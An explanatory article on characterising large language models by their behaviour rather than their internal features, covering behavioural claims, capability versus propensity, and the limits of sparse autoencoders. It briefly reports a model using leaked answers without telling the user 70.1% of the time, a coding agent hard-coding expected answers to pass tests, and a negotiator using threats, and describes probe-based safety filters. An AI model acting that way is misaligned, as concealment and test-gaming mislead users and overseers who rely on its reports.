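# Describing large neural networks by their behaviour instead of their learned representations

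## What a large network learns, and what it means to describe it by its behaviour

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic with a large store of numbers. The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude hold billions of these numbers, which an automatic training procedure repeatedly adjusts to fit examples. Nobody has a full account of what the numbers encode, so the people who build, test and regulate these models describe them mostly from the outside, by recording what a model does with given inputs under given conditions. Such a record is called a *behavioural characterisation*. A separate line of research, *mechanistic interpretability*, tries to work out how the arithmetic inside the network produces the output.

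### Weights, activations and representations

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. To predict well, a toy model should favour a word like "muddy" after "the river bank was" and a word like "closed" after "the savings bank was", so it has to keep track of which kind of bank the text is about.

The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of *layers*, each of which updates them. The stored numbers that the layers multiply by are the *weights*, and they stay the same whatever the text. The numbers that the model computes along the way are the *activations*, and they change with every input. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, each layer adds its results to a running total:

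new activations = old activations + attention output + MLP output

The attention step carries information from one position in the text to another, here from "river" to "bank". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the numbers at each position separately.

Suppose that at the word "bank" the toy model has only two activations: (3, 1) after "river" and (1, 3) after "savings". Both activations are positive in both sentences, so neither is active for only one meaning. But the first minus the second is +2 after "river" and −2 after "savings", and a later layer can use this difference to favour "muddy" in the first case and "closed" in the second. The pattern of activations is a *representation* because it carries information that the network uses. The direction (1, −1), which separates the two cases, is a candidate *feature*, meaning a single unit of representation. A real model has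 thousands of activations per token at each layer, and the directions of interest can involve all of them.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), counts a direction as a feature only if it both carries information and makes a causal difference to what the model does. In the toy model, a researcher could test for a causal difference by adding twice the direction (1, −1) to the activations for "savings bank", which turns (1, 3) into (3, 1). If the model now continues with "muddy", the direction affects its output.

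Philosophers have also argued for a stricter use of "representation". Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, notes that machine-learning researchers apply the word to almost any state between input and output, and proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for representation: the internal state carries information about something, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to that thing, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind the behaviour. For example, a paper map of Toronto carries information about the streets and about the ink at the printing works, but a walker navigating by it uses only the street layout, so it represents the streets and not the ink. A large network presumably holds a great deal of both kinds of information, and its activations alone are not enough to distinguish them.

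### Why nobody can read the weights like source code

A model's weights and design are, in one sense, a complete description of it, because together they determine the probability of every next token after every possible text. But that description still has to be translated into terms a person can understand. A programmer writes source code for a purpose, names its parts and groups related steps, so a reader can often open one function and learn a rule that the program really follows. Large programs can also be too complex to understand fully, but a reader can usually find somewhere to start. With a neural network, people write the training procedure, and the procedure produces the weights. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

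The toy model shows why the individual numbers help so little. If we replace its two activations with their sum and their difference, so that (3, 1) becomes (4, 2) and (1, 3) becomes (4, −2), and adjust the weights on either side to compensate, the weights change but every output stays the same. So no single weight meant "river". The running total of a real transformer can be rewritten in the same way, because no operation singles out its individual axes. The axes do matter inside the MLP steps, where a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, but individual units there often respond to several unrelated concepts. One proposed explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Researchers use tools such as *sparse autoencoders*, which are small auxiliary networks, to separate the features.

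### The six parts of a behavioural claim

The alternative is to treat the network as a closed box. In the formal definition that Barez and colleagues give, an investigator studies a model *f* through pairs (*x*, *f*(*x*)), with the inputs *x* drawn from a finite test set. That is a sound core, but a commercial model reaches its users wrapped in instructions, tools and filters, and testers can question it in many ways. A behavioural characterisation that someone else could check or rely on needs six parts:

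1. **System and settings:** the weights, plus everything around them that can alter the output, such as filters, tools and the *system prompt* (standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation).
2. **Input distribution:** the population of inputs from which the testers took their cases.
3. **Elicitation:** how they tried to bring the behaviour out, for instance with one question or a long conversation, with one attempt or many.
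4. **Measure:** what they counted, and by what standard.
5. **Result:** the value they obtained.
6. **Uncertainty:** how far that value might move if they repeated the test.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company's report on the two models' tests and safeguards, supplies all six for one result. Written out in full, the claim is this:

The final version of Claude Fable 5.1 was tested through Anthropic's API with its reasoning mode on, no system prompt and none of the public product's extra safeguards. It received harmful or clearly policy-violating requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages, each as a single message. Its response did not facilitate the requested harm in 94.67% of cases (± 0.73 percentage points), under deliberately conservative grading.

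Anthropic does not define the ± in that table, although it labels the error bars on many of its charts as 95% confidence intervals.

Changing one part of the system can change the rate a lot. On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, the same weights run with a system prompt that includes safety instructions. The rate there was 99.53% (± 0.08), which means failures fell from about 53 in a thousand to about 5.

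Grading matters as much. In one test conversation, the model declined to name an injection dose but then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic counts such responses as failures if they give enough procedural detail, even though many of them discourage drug use. A laxer grader would have reported a higher pass rate for the same text. The measured rates are also uncertain. In long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately throughout in 60% of cases and the earlier Claude Mythos 5 in 54%. Each figure has a margin of error of ±14 points, so the difference doesn't justify preferring either model.

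People usually quote a *benchmark score* as a result with the name of a test. The name identifies the inputs and the measure, but people tend to leave out the settings, elicitation and uncertainty. A score can become a behavioural characterisation once those details are included.

A *specification* is a statement of intended behaviour, such as a developer's usage policy or the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. If a test shows the model behaving differently, the model has failed to meet the specification, whereas a behavioural claim that the test contradicts is false.

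A *mechanistic explanation* describes how a model produces its output. "The toy model continues 'river bank' with 'muddy'" is a behavioural claim, while "it does so because of the direction (1, −1)" is a mechanistic one. Evidence for the behavioural claim does not settle the mechanistic one because, as Barez and colleagues stress, two models with identical inputs and outputs may carry out very different computations.

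### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Behavioural claims can describe a *capability*, which is something a model can do, or a *propensity*, which is something it tends to do, and the two are easy to confuse. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) gives the example of a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but favours people of a certain age or gender. It would pass a capability test because it can find the best allocation when those factors are absent, but it would still allocate work unfairly.

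The same authors argue that the two need different mathematics. In the standard model of ability testing, the chance of success on a task rises steadily with the test-taker's ability:

P(success) = σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

Here *θ* is the ability, *b* the difficulty of the task, *a* the sharpness of the transition, and σ an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. A propensity can be too strong as well as too weak, so each task gets a lower limit *b*ₗ and an upper limit *b*ᵤ, and, apart from a scaling factor,

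P(success) ∝ σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*ₗ)) × σ(*a*(*b*ᵤ − *θ*))

which is high only when *θ* lies between the limits. One of their items offers $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, or $500 with a probability of 1%. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best on average. An over-cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the last factor becomes 1 and the ability formula returns, which makes capability the special case where there is no such thing as too much.

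Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push six families of language models up and down four such scales, and they predicted performance better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone. The gain looks narrow, however. A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), traces it to the tendency to answer without the necessary knowledge, on benchmarks where the supplied passage left half the questions unanswerable. The battery extends the method to 28 propensities, from risk aversion to need for power, on a scale from −3 to +3. The scales are still coarse. A second language model that rated the test items blind recovered the exact intended range for 30.5% of them and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

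The distinction between capability and propensity matters for elicitation. Anyone measuring a capability has reason to push the model hard, because a model that gives up early looks weaker than it is. On ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get in exploiting 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 once without interruption and once with a prompt to keep trying whenever it stopped early. The average score rose from 11.80 to 12.61 out of 16 steps towards a full exploit. If the test were measuring a propensity, the same encouragement would change the behaviour being measured. The 94.67% in the worked claim measures a propensity, because it is the rate at which the model held back, and it is little evidence of what the model could have written.

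### One set of weights, two descriptions

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are a hard case for any description of "the model" because they are two configurations of the same network, with identical weights. Anthropic released both in September 2026. Fable 5.1 is open to the general public and has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards and is available to vetted users. A complete list of the network's representations would be the same for both.

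Their behaviour differs sharply in places. A *probe* (a small detector that reads the network's activations) checks each request to Fable 5.1 for signs of cybersecurity content. A separate language model examines whatever the probe flags and helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so a description of Fable 5.1's behaviour on those requests actually describes another network. Anthropic reports that these filters fired consistently across all its tests of cyber capability. It inferred from this that Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on such tasks, and published no separate cyber capability scores for Fable 5.1.

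The six-part form can describe this case because its first part is the whole system, of which the weights are only one component. Which system to describe depends on the question. To assess the risk from the underlying model, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on cyber tasks with its safeguards off. Someone deciding whether to let employees use the public product needs results for Fable 5.1 with all its safeguards on. The product name is a poor guide to which system was tested here, because the 94.67% appears in a row labelled "Claude Fable 5.1" but comes from a run without the safeguards that distinguish Fable.

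Testing one configuration gives a rough idea of how another with the same weights will behave. When Anthropic announced the previous pair, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it tested the alignment of Mythos 5 and concluded that Fable 5's would be similar, since the underlying model was the same. For the 5.1 pair, Anthropic also ran its automated audit with the filters and the handover in place. In this audit, one model probes another in simulated scenarios and a third scores the transcripts. Handing over to another model made several scores slightly worse, because that model was less well aligned than Fable 5.1, though it was also less able to give dangerous help. The inference was therefore roughly right, but studying Fable 5.1's weights alone would not have revealed this small side effect of the safeguard.

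### The same deal by persuasion or by threats

Another difficulty is that two systems can get the same result in different ways. The position paper *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) describes two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by listening for shared interests and persuading, the other by threatening. A buyer who compared them only by the size of the discount would rate them equal and learn nothing about how they negotiate, which is the difference that matters most.

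The paper states the problem precisely. Let π be an agent's *policy*, its way of choosing actions, let *M*(π) be its score, and let φ(π) be a property someone cares about, such as whether it uses threats. If two policies have *M*(π₁) = *M*(π₂) but φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂), the score *M* does not *identify* φ. A behavioural test adds another measure *B*, computed from the record of what the agent did, that differs whenever φ differs. For the negotiators, *B* could be the number of threats in the transcript. For two programming agents that both pass every test, one by hard-coding the expected answers and the other by repairing the fault, *B* could be the size and structure of their edits.

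Real systems show the same pattern as the invented negotiators. Cherep and colleagues point to robotics work in which a controller that could only switch its motors fully on or fully off matched conventional controllers on standard benchmarks, although such jerky control can damage physical hardware. Anthropic reports something similar for language models. When it gave Mythos 5.1 programming tasks whose files happened to contain the solution, the model used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. A test that checks only whether the code works would score those runs the same as honest ones.

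These cases make the definition of a behavioural characterisation more precise without overturning it. "Both agents obtained the discount" is a true behavioural claim, but it rests on a narrow measure. Behaviour, as Cherep and colleagues use the term, covers the whole pattern of action between an agent and its surroundings. That includes the threats, which anyone can find in the transcript without examining the network's internals. The tester has the harder task of thinking of the property before choosing a measure that could detect it. For example, counting threats would not distinguish a negotiator who never deceives from one who lies politely.

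## Why nobody can list all the features of a large model

Researchers would have less need to test a large model from the outside if they could list all its features and work out what each one did. The main argument that they can't is that a large model probably has far more features than they have found, and many of these stand for things that seldom come up in text. The rarer a thing is, the more computation it takes to find its feature. Nearly all the evidence comes from one tool, the sparse autoencoder, so some of the difficulty may come from the tool rather than the models.

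### More features than dimensions

A space with *n* dimensions can have at most *n* directions at right angles to one another. If a model kept its features at right angles, a layer with 5,000 activations could hold at most 5,000 features, and a researcher could hope to list them all. Under superposition, the features' directions overlap slightly, so a layer can hold more features than it has activations.

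The smallest example stores two features in one number. The number is +1 for a French text, −1 for a text that mentions a dog, and 0 for a text with neither feature. A later layer reads off "French" by turning negative values into zero, and reads off "dog" by flipping the sign first and then doing the same. The scheme fails on a French text that mentions a dog, because the two values cancel out. This is called *interference*, and it hardly ever happens if both features are rare. Removing negative values is essential. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a purely linear reading would lose at least half of the variation in each feature.

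In a layer with thousands of dimensions, each overlap can be tiny. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation*, work out how many features then fit. Suppose that at most *k* features are active in any one text, and that any two directions overlap by less than ε/*k*. The active features can then disturb a reading by less than *k* × ε/*k* = ε in total. Random directions in a large enough space overlap this little, and for *m* features "large enough" means a number of dimensions proportional to

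*k*² log *m*

The width a layer needs grows with the logarithm of *m*, the number of features, so for a fixed *k*, doubling the width roughly squares the number of features the layer can hold. A layer that can hold 10,000 features could hold about 100 million at twice the width.

This theorem gives the number of features a layer could store, and a trained model may use only a little of that capacity. The model also has to compute its features before it can store them, and Shi and colleagues describe families of tasks for which computing features takes more width than storing them. So researchers can't work out the number of features from a layer's width and have to examine the model itself.

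### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to try to undo superposition. They run the model over a large body of text and record the activations *x* of one layer at every token. They then train the SAE, a second, smaller network, to rewrite each *x* as a sum of a few directions from a long *dictionary*. Each direction in the dictionary is a candidate feature.

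The first half of this network, the encoder, computes how active each feature is:

*f*ᵢ(*x*) = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is a list of weights for feature *i*, *b*ᵢ is an offset, and ReLU is the function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations from a constant *c* and the features' directions *d*ᵢ:

*x̂* = *c* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

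Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following *loss* as small as possible, averaged over the recorded activations:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The first term measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the real ones. The second is a penalty for every active feature, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, the network could use thousands of features for every token and rebuild the activations perfectly, but nobody would learn anything from the result. The penalty includes the length ‖*d*ᵢ‖ because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking *f*ᵢ and lengthening *d*ᵢ to match.

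The toy model from earlier, with activations (3, 1) at "river bank" and (1, 3) at "savings bank", needs a dictionary of only two features. Let *c* be (2, 2) and the offsets zero. The "river" feature has encoder weights (½, −½) and direction (1, −1), and the "savings" feature has the same numbers with the signs reversed. For (3, 1), the river feature comes to 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the savings feature comes to −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The decoder then gives (2, 2) + 1 × (1, −1) = (3, 1), which matches the original activations. The two directions point opposite ways along one line, as in the French-and-dog scheme.

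A real dictionary has thousands or millions of unlabelled features. To interpret a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most and guess what those texts have in common. They can then raise or lower the feature's activation and check whether the model's output changes as expected.

### The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers had used this method mostly on small models until Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of three sizes on one layer halfway through the network.

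| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Live features (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

A *dead* feature is one that was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Most dead features are probably wasted capacity, but a working feature would also count as dead if its subject came up only once in a billion tokens.

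One of the live features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the researchers had trained the dictionary on text alone. When they set this feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a time, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

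The dictionary was also incomplete. Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary. To search for each borough's feature, they gave the model a phrase naming the borough and took the five features that were most active at the end of the phrase. Sonnet then described what those features responded to, and a person judged whether any description picked out the borough.

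Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of the total number of features, but thought they had probably found too few by orders of magnitude, even in that one layer. They expected that finding every feature in every layer would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models". They published no calculation to support this judgement, but their data allow a rough one.

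### A concept that appears once in a billion tokens

Templeton and colleagues took between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each one's name occurred in text similar to the training data. They then checked which concepts had a feature. Common elements nearly always had one and rare elements mostly did not. In all three dictionaries, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of its own feature was slightly below

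1 / (number of live features)

By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live features to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The largest Sonnet dictionary had about 12 million, so it would need about 83 times as many.

The researchers speculate that the rule comes from Zipf's law, the observation that the *n*th most common item in a collection is often about 1/*n* as common as the first. If a dictionary of *N* features covers roughly the *N* most common concepts, the rarest of these will have a frequency proportional to 1/*N*.

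The compute needed to train a dictionary of features grows faster than the dictionary. Each training step updates the whole dictionary, so the compute is proportional to the number of features, *N*, times the number of steps. A larger dictionary also needs more steps, because its rarest concepts have to appear in the text often enough to be learned. If each feature needs a fixed number of examples, the amount of text grows in proportion to *N* and the compute in proportion to *N*². An 83-fold larger dictionary then needs 83², or about 6,900, times as much compute.

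The least certain part of this calculation is the amount of text. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of many sizes on OpenAI's GPT-4 and found that the text needed for training to settle grew only as the dictionary size *N* to the power 0.65. They add that this trend must eventually break, because the number of examples per feature would otherwise shrink towards zero.

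| How the training text grows | How the cost grows | Cost of an 83-fold larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | *N* | 83 times |
| As *N*^0.65 (Gao and colleagues) | *N*^1.65 | about 1,500 times |
| In proportion to *N* | *N*² | about 6,900 times |

The calculation also assumes that the share of live features stays at 35%, although it fell steeply as the Sonnet dictionaries grew. It extrapolates the frequency rule well beyond the data, since the three dictionaries span only a factor of 12 in live features. The rule is also based on single words, which are easy to count, unlike concepts such as sarcasm.

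A concept without its own feature may still be present as a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. So the rule gives the dictionary size needed for each rare concept to have its own entry, but a complete description may need fewer entries.

These multiples can't be converted into an absolute cost, because Anthropic did not publish the cost of the original dictionary. For an open model, we can at least calculate how large a dictionary would be. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of dictionaries for the Qwen family of models, gives the width of Qwen3.5-27B as 5,120 activations per layer. A billion-feature dictionary for one layer would therefore need 5,120 numbers per feature for the encoder and the same again for the decoder, or about 10 trillion in total. That is some 380 times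 the model's 27 billion weights.

If the work per token rises in the same proportion, training this dictionary on 100 billion tokens, in which the rare concept would appear about 100 times, would take as much computation as training the 64-layer model itself on 38 trillion tokens. This estimate is crude, and software that skips inactive features would lower it, but it makes Anthropic's judgement look reasonable.

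### Larger and cheaper dictionaries since 2024

OpenAI's work on GPT-4 came out within weeks of the Sonnet study. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on 40 billion tokens, and only 7% of the features were dead. That left about 15 million live features, more than in an Anthropic dictionary twice the size. Many of the dead features in the Sonnet dictionaries were therefore avoidable.

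The GPT-4 dictionary still lost a lot of information. When the researchers replaced the real activations with the rebuilt ones, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the damage with that of setting the whole layer to zero. That score is misleadingly high because zeroing a layer does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), the company's announcement of the work, estimated that a full map of a leading model might take "billions or trillions of features". The researchers also found that larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy.

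Later public releases have mostly covered more layers with smaller dictionaries. Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% of the training compute of its Gemma 2 9B model to make Gemma Scope, a collection for the Gemma 2 family. The follow-up, Gemma Scope 2, covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights. Making it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters (Google DeepMind, 2025). But its widest dictionaries have about a million features, at four layers per model (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper, 2025). If the frequency rule holds for Gemma, these dictionaries would miss most concepts that appear less than once in a million tokens.

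*Qwen-Scope* covers all the layers of seven models, with between 32,000 and 128,000 features per dictionary. Even at this modest size, one complete set for Qwen3.5-27B, with about 80,000 features at each of 64 layers, has some 54 billion weights, twice as many as the model itself. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, a separate project at Alibaba, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) call training such sets "highly resource-intensive". They covered every layer of two small Qwen models but only the first nine of the 36 layers in the 8-billion-weight version.

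Size may not be the only obstacle. Shi and colleagues report a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to dictionaries of *N* features for one layer of Gemma 2 9B:

share of variance unexplained = 0.186 + 2.708 × *N*^−0.317

Under this formula, a million features would leave about 22% unexplained, a billion about 19%, and an infinitely large dictionary 18.6%. This 18.6% constant is an extrapolation, and a different kind of dictionary might leave less unexplained, but Gao and colleagues needed a similar constant to fit their own results. One possible reason for the constant is that some of what a layer represents is not a sparse sum of directions.

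Unexplained variance is also a poor guide to how much of the model's behaviour a dictionary misses. In an Anthropic experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, researchers split the activations for a concept into a small part, chosen for its effect on the words the model later produces, and a large remainder. The small part held 6 to 7% of the variance. Replacing it with the same part from a second concept put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was replaced. A dictionary that misses a few per cent of the variance could therefore be missing something important or almost nothing.

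Tests with a known answer confirm that dictionaries miss features. A model trained on chess games has to keep track of the board, so researchers can check whether a dictionary contains features for particular pieces on particular squares. In work by Karvonen and colleagues, reviewed by Shi and colleagues, the best dictionaries scored 0.48 out of 1, although simple detectors trained for each property of the board scored 0.98, which shows that the information was in the model.

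In another experiment in the survey, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known directions and gave the dictionary exactly 3,200 entries. When some features were much more common than others, two popular designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most common. Other designs recovered up to 43%. A dictionary can therefore miss rare features even when it has room for them, although its design makes a large difference.

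### Labels are cheap, but good checks are not

Language models have largely removed the need for people to interpret features by hand, which nobody could do for 12 million of them. In 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested an automatic procedure in which a language model is given several snippets that activate a feature, with the relevant words marked, and describes what they have in common. In one example, the marked words are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so a sensible label would mention idioms.

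EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, would cost about $1,300 with an open model or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. At the group's July 2024 prices, labels alone for a billion features would cost between $160,000 and $3.4 million, depending on the model used. A large AI company could easily pay that for one layer, so the cost of labelling is a weak reason to think a full list is impossible.

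Someone also has to check the labels. In EleutherAI's basic check, a language model is given a label and a mixture of snippets and has to pick out the ones that activate the feature. The published price of $125 to $2,540 per million features covers five snippets per label. The group's full test uses 70, which at the same rate would cost between about $1.8 million and $36 million for a billion features. A large company could still afford that, but the check is not very demanding.

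Gao and colleagues describe a feature that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word *stop*" can score well on this feature, because it covers every case that activates the feature, and random snippets rarely contain the other uses of "stop" that would expose the mistake. The problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, where the features are more specific. When EleutherAI asked a model to write new sentences to match the labels, the sentences for a significant fraction of the labels did not activate the feature.

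Some features are also easier to interpret from their effects on the model's output than from the text that activates them. EleutherAI found one that made the model more likely to write "she" or "her", which nobody could guess from the unrelated function words and punctuation that activated it.

The most troubling result is that a feature can have a good label even though training has hardly moved its direction. In an experiment that Shi and colleagues review, Korznikov and colleagues froze part of the dictionary at random starting values, or held its directions close to them, and trained only the rest. These dictionaries scored 0.87 on automatic labelling, against 0.90 for normal ones. The two kinds differ more on other tests. For example, normal dictionaries are much better when researchers use them to control how GPT-2 chooses between two names in a sentence.

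Changing a feature and observing the output gives better evidence that the model uses the feature, but it takes much more computation. Templeton and colleagues needed a separate run of the model for each feature they switched off at each position in the text. They chose which features to test with the help of a faster approximation, whose results correlated at 0.8 with the real effects. Testing a billion features on 100 texts each would take 100 billion runs. At 100 tokens per text, the model would have to process 10 trillion tokens, which is on the scale of the text used to train a large model.

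Evaluating even small dictionaries can take more processor time than training them. Shi and colleagues cite an audit of the standard quality tests that used about 84 hours of processor time to train dictionaries and 500 to 650 hours to evaluate them.

Even if someone paid to label a billion features, a person reading one label per second without sleeping would need nearly 32 years to read them all, and would still not know how the features work together.

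### Could better methods make the list affordable?

All of these obstacles depend on current methods, and some have already shrunk considerably. The share of dead features fell from 65% to 7% between two studies published weeks apart, largely because of a better starting point for training and an extra term in the loss. McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries that span several layers, which normally takes computation that grows with the square of the number of layers. They used software that skips inactive features, so the computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead.

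Templeton and colleagues suggested two further ways to make dictionary learning more efficient. The first was to divide a dictionary into specialised parts and use only some of them for each token, which *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) develops. The second was to learn rare features from fewer examples. Researchers usually choose one layer in advance, but *ScopeSAE* (2026) lets the choice of layer vary, so that a single dictionary is not limited to what one layer represents.

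Compute savings of this kind would have to be very large to change the conclusion. If the estimate of 6,900 is right, a method that used a hundredth of the compute would still need 69 times as much as the largest Sonnet dictionary, and would cover only one layer and concepts that occur at least once per billion tokens. If the lower estimate of 1,500 is right, the method would need 15 times as much, which a company might be willing to use if it badly wanted the result.

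A more promising reply is that a flat list is the wrong format. A billion separate directions in a layer 5,120 activations wide would take about 5 trillion numbers to write down. Qwen3.5-27B has only 27 billion weights, so it can't have learned them all independently. If it represents that many things, it must build most of them from shared parts, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" combine into New York City. A method that found the parts and the rules for combining them might produce a far shorter description than any dictionary, so estimates of the resources needed to list every feature don't prove that a full description is impossible. But nobody has yet found such a description for a large model, and it would also have to account for the structure that sparse dictionaries leave out.

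Even with more efficient methods, nobody would know when the list was finished. Anthropic's researchers discovered the missing boroughs by checking against London's published list, and the chess researchers could compare their dictionaries with the rules of the game. No such reference exists for everything a language model has learned, so researchers find a gap only where they think to look for one. Dictionaries of different sizes also divide up the same concepts differently, so it is unclear what a complete list would contain. McDougall and colleagues say they are now less interested in new dictionary designs than in using the existing ones on particular problems, such as working out why a model behaves strangely, which they can do without a complete list.

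## Whether there is one correct list of features

Chemists could fill in the periodic table because no element is a mixture of other elements and every laboratory that purifies gold gets the same substance, so a gap in the table meant a missing element. A list of a model's features needs similar units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of features as *canonical* if it is complete (nothing is missing), atomic (no feature is made of other features) and unique (no alternative set is equally good). In researchers' tests, the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders produce have met none of these conditions.

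### Small dictionaries miss features and large ones combine them

Some London boroughs were missing from Anthropic's dictionaries, a sign that the dictionaries were incomplete. Leask and colleagues asked whether a larger dictionary adds new information or only divides the old information more finely. They trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, a method they call *stitching*. If the smaller dictionary then rebuilds the activations more accurately, the added feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the result gets worse, the two dictionaries overlap and the sum counts the same information twice.

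There were too many combinations to test, so the researchers used the *cosine* between two directions as a shortcut. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They classed a feature as new if its cosine with every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, meaning an angle of more than about 45 degrees. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were missing from the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". On text that activated it, the smallest dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger dictionary's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

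Larger dictionaries have a different fault, which comes from the penalty for active features. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose each colour and shape has its own direction of length 1, at right angles to the others. A dictionary could have six features, one per colour and one per shape, or nine, one per coloured shape. For a blue square, the six-feature dictionary activates "blue" and "square", for a penalty of 2λ. The nine-feature dictionary activates only "blue square", for a penalty of about 1.41λ, because the sum of the blue and square directions has length √2. Both dictionaries can reconstruct the activations equally well, so training favours the nine combinations if the dictionary is large enough, even though the model represents only the six separate colours and shapes.

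The researchers tested whether real features are combinations of this kind by training a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in one GPT-2 dictionary, as if the directions were activations. This *meta-dictionary* had 2,304 features and represented each direction with about four of them. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. It split a feature for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time when given only descriptions of the parts, compared with 20% for guessing.

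The meta-dictionary explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts may leave out some of what many features contain. The parts may not be atomic either, because they come from another sparse autoencoder, which is also trained to keep few features active. Leask and colleagues also tested only dictionaries much smaller than Anthropic's.

A feature can also fail to activate in cases that its label covers. Barez and colleagues describe a "starts with S" feature that does not activate on the word "short", because a separate feature for "short" activates instead. Researchers call this *feature absorption*. A list of features could therefore include the right concept and still be wrong about when the model represents it.

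### Different random starts produce different lists

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, which depend on a setting called the *seed*. If a model had one true list of features and the method could find it, every seed should lead to the same list, perhaps in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training sparse autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changing only the seed.

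They used a standard algorithm to pair each feature in one dictionary with exactly one in the other, so that the paired directions were as similar as possible overall. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions. A feature counted as shared only if it was paired with the same feature both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. In a dictionary of 32,000 features for the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were. Comparing more seeds matched more features, but slowly. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries overlapped less, which is evidence against the idea that scale will produce one correct list.

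Many of the unshared features still made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic check. Its closest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments of longer words. Someone who trained only the second dictionary would not have found the first feature.

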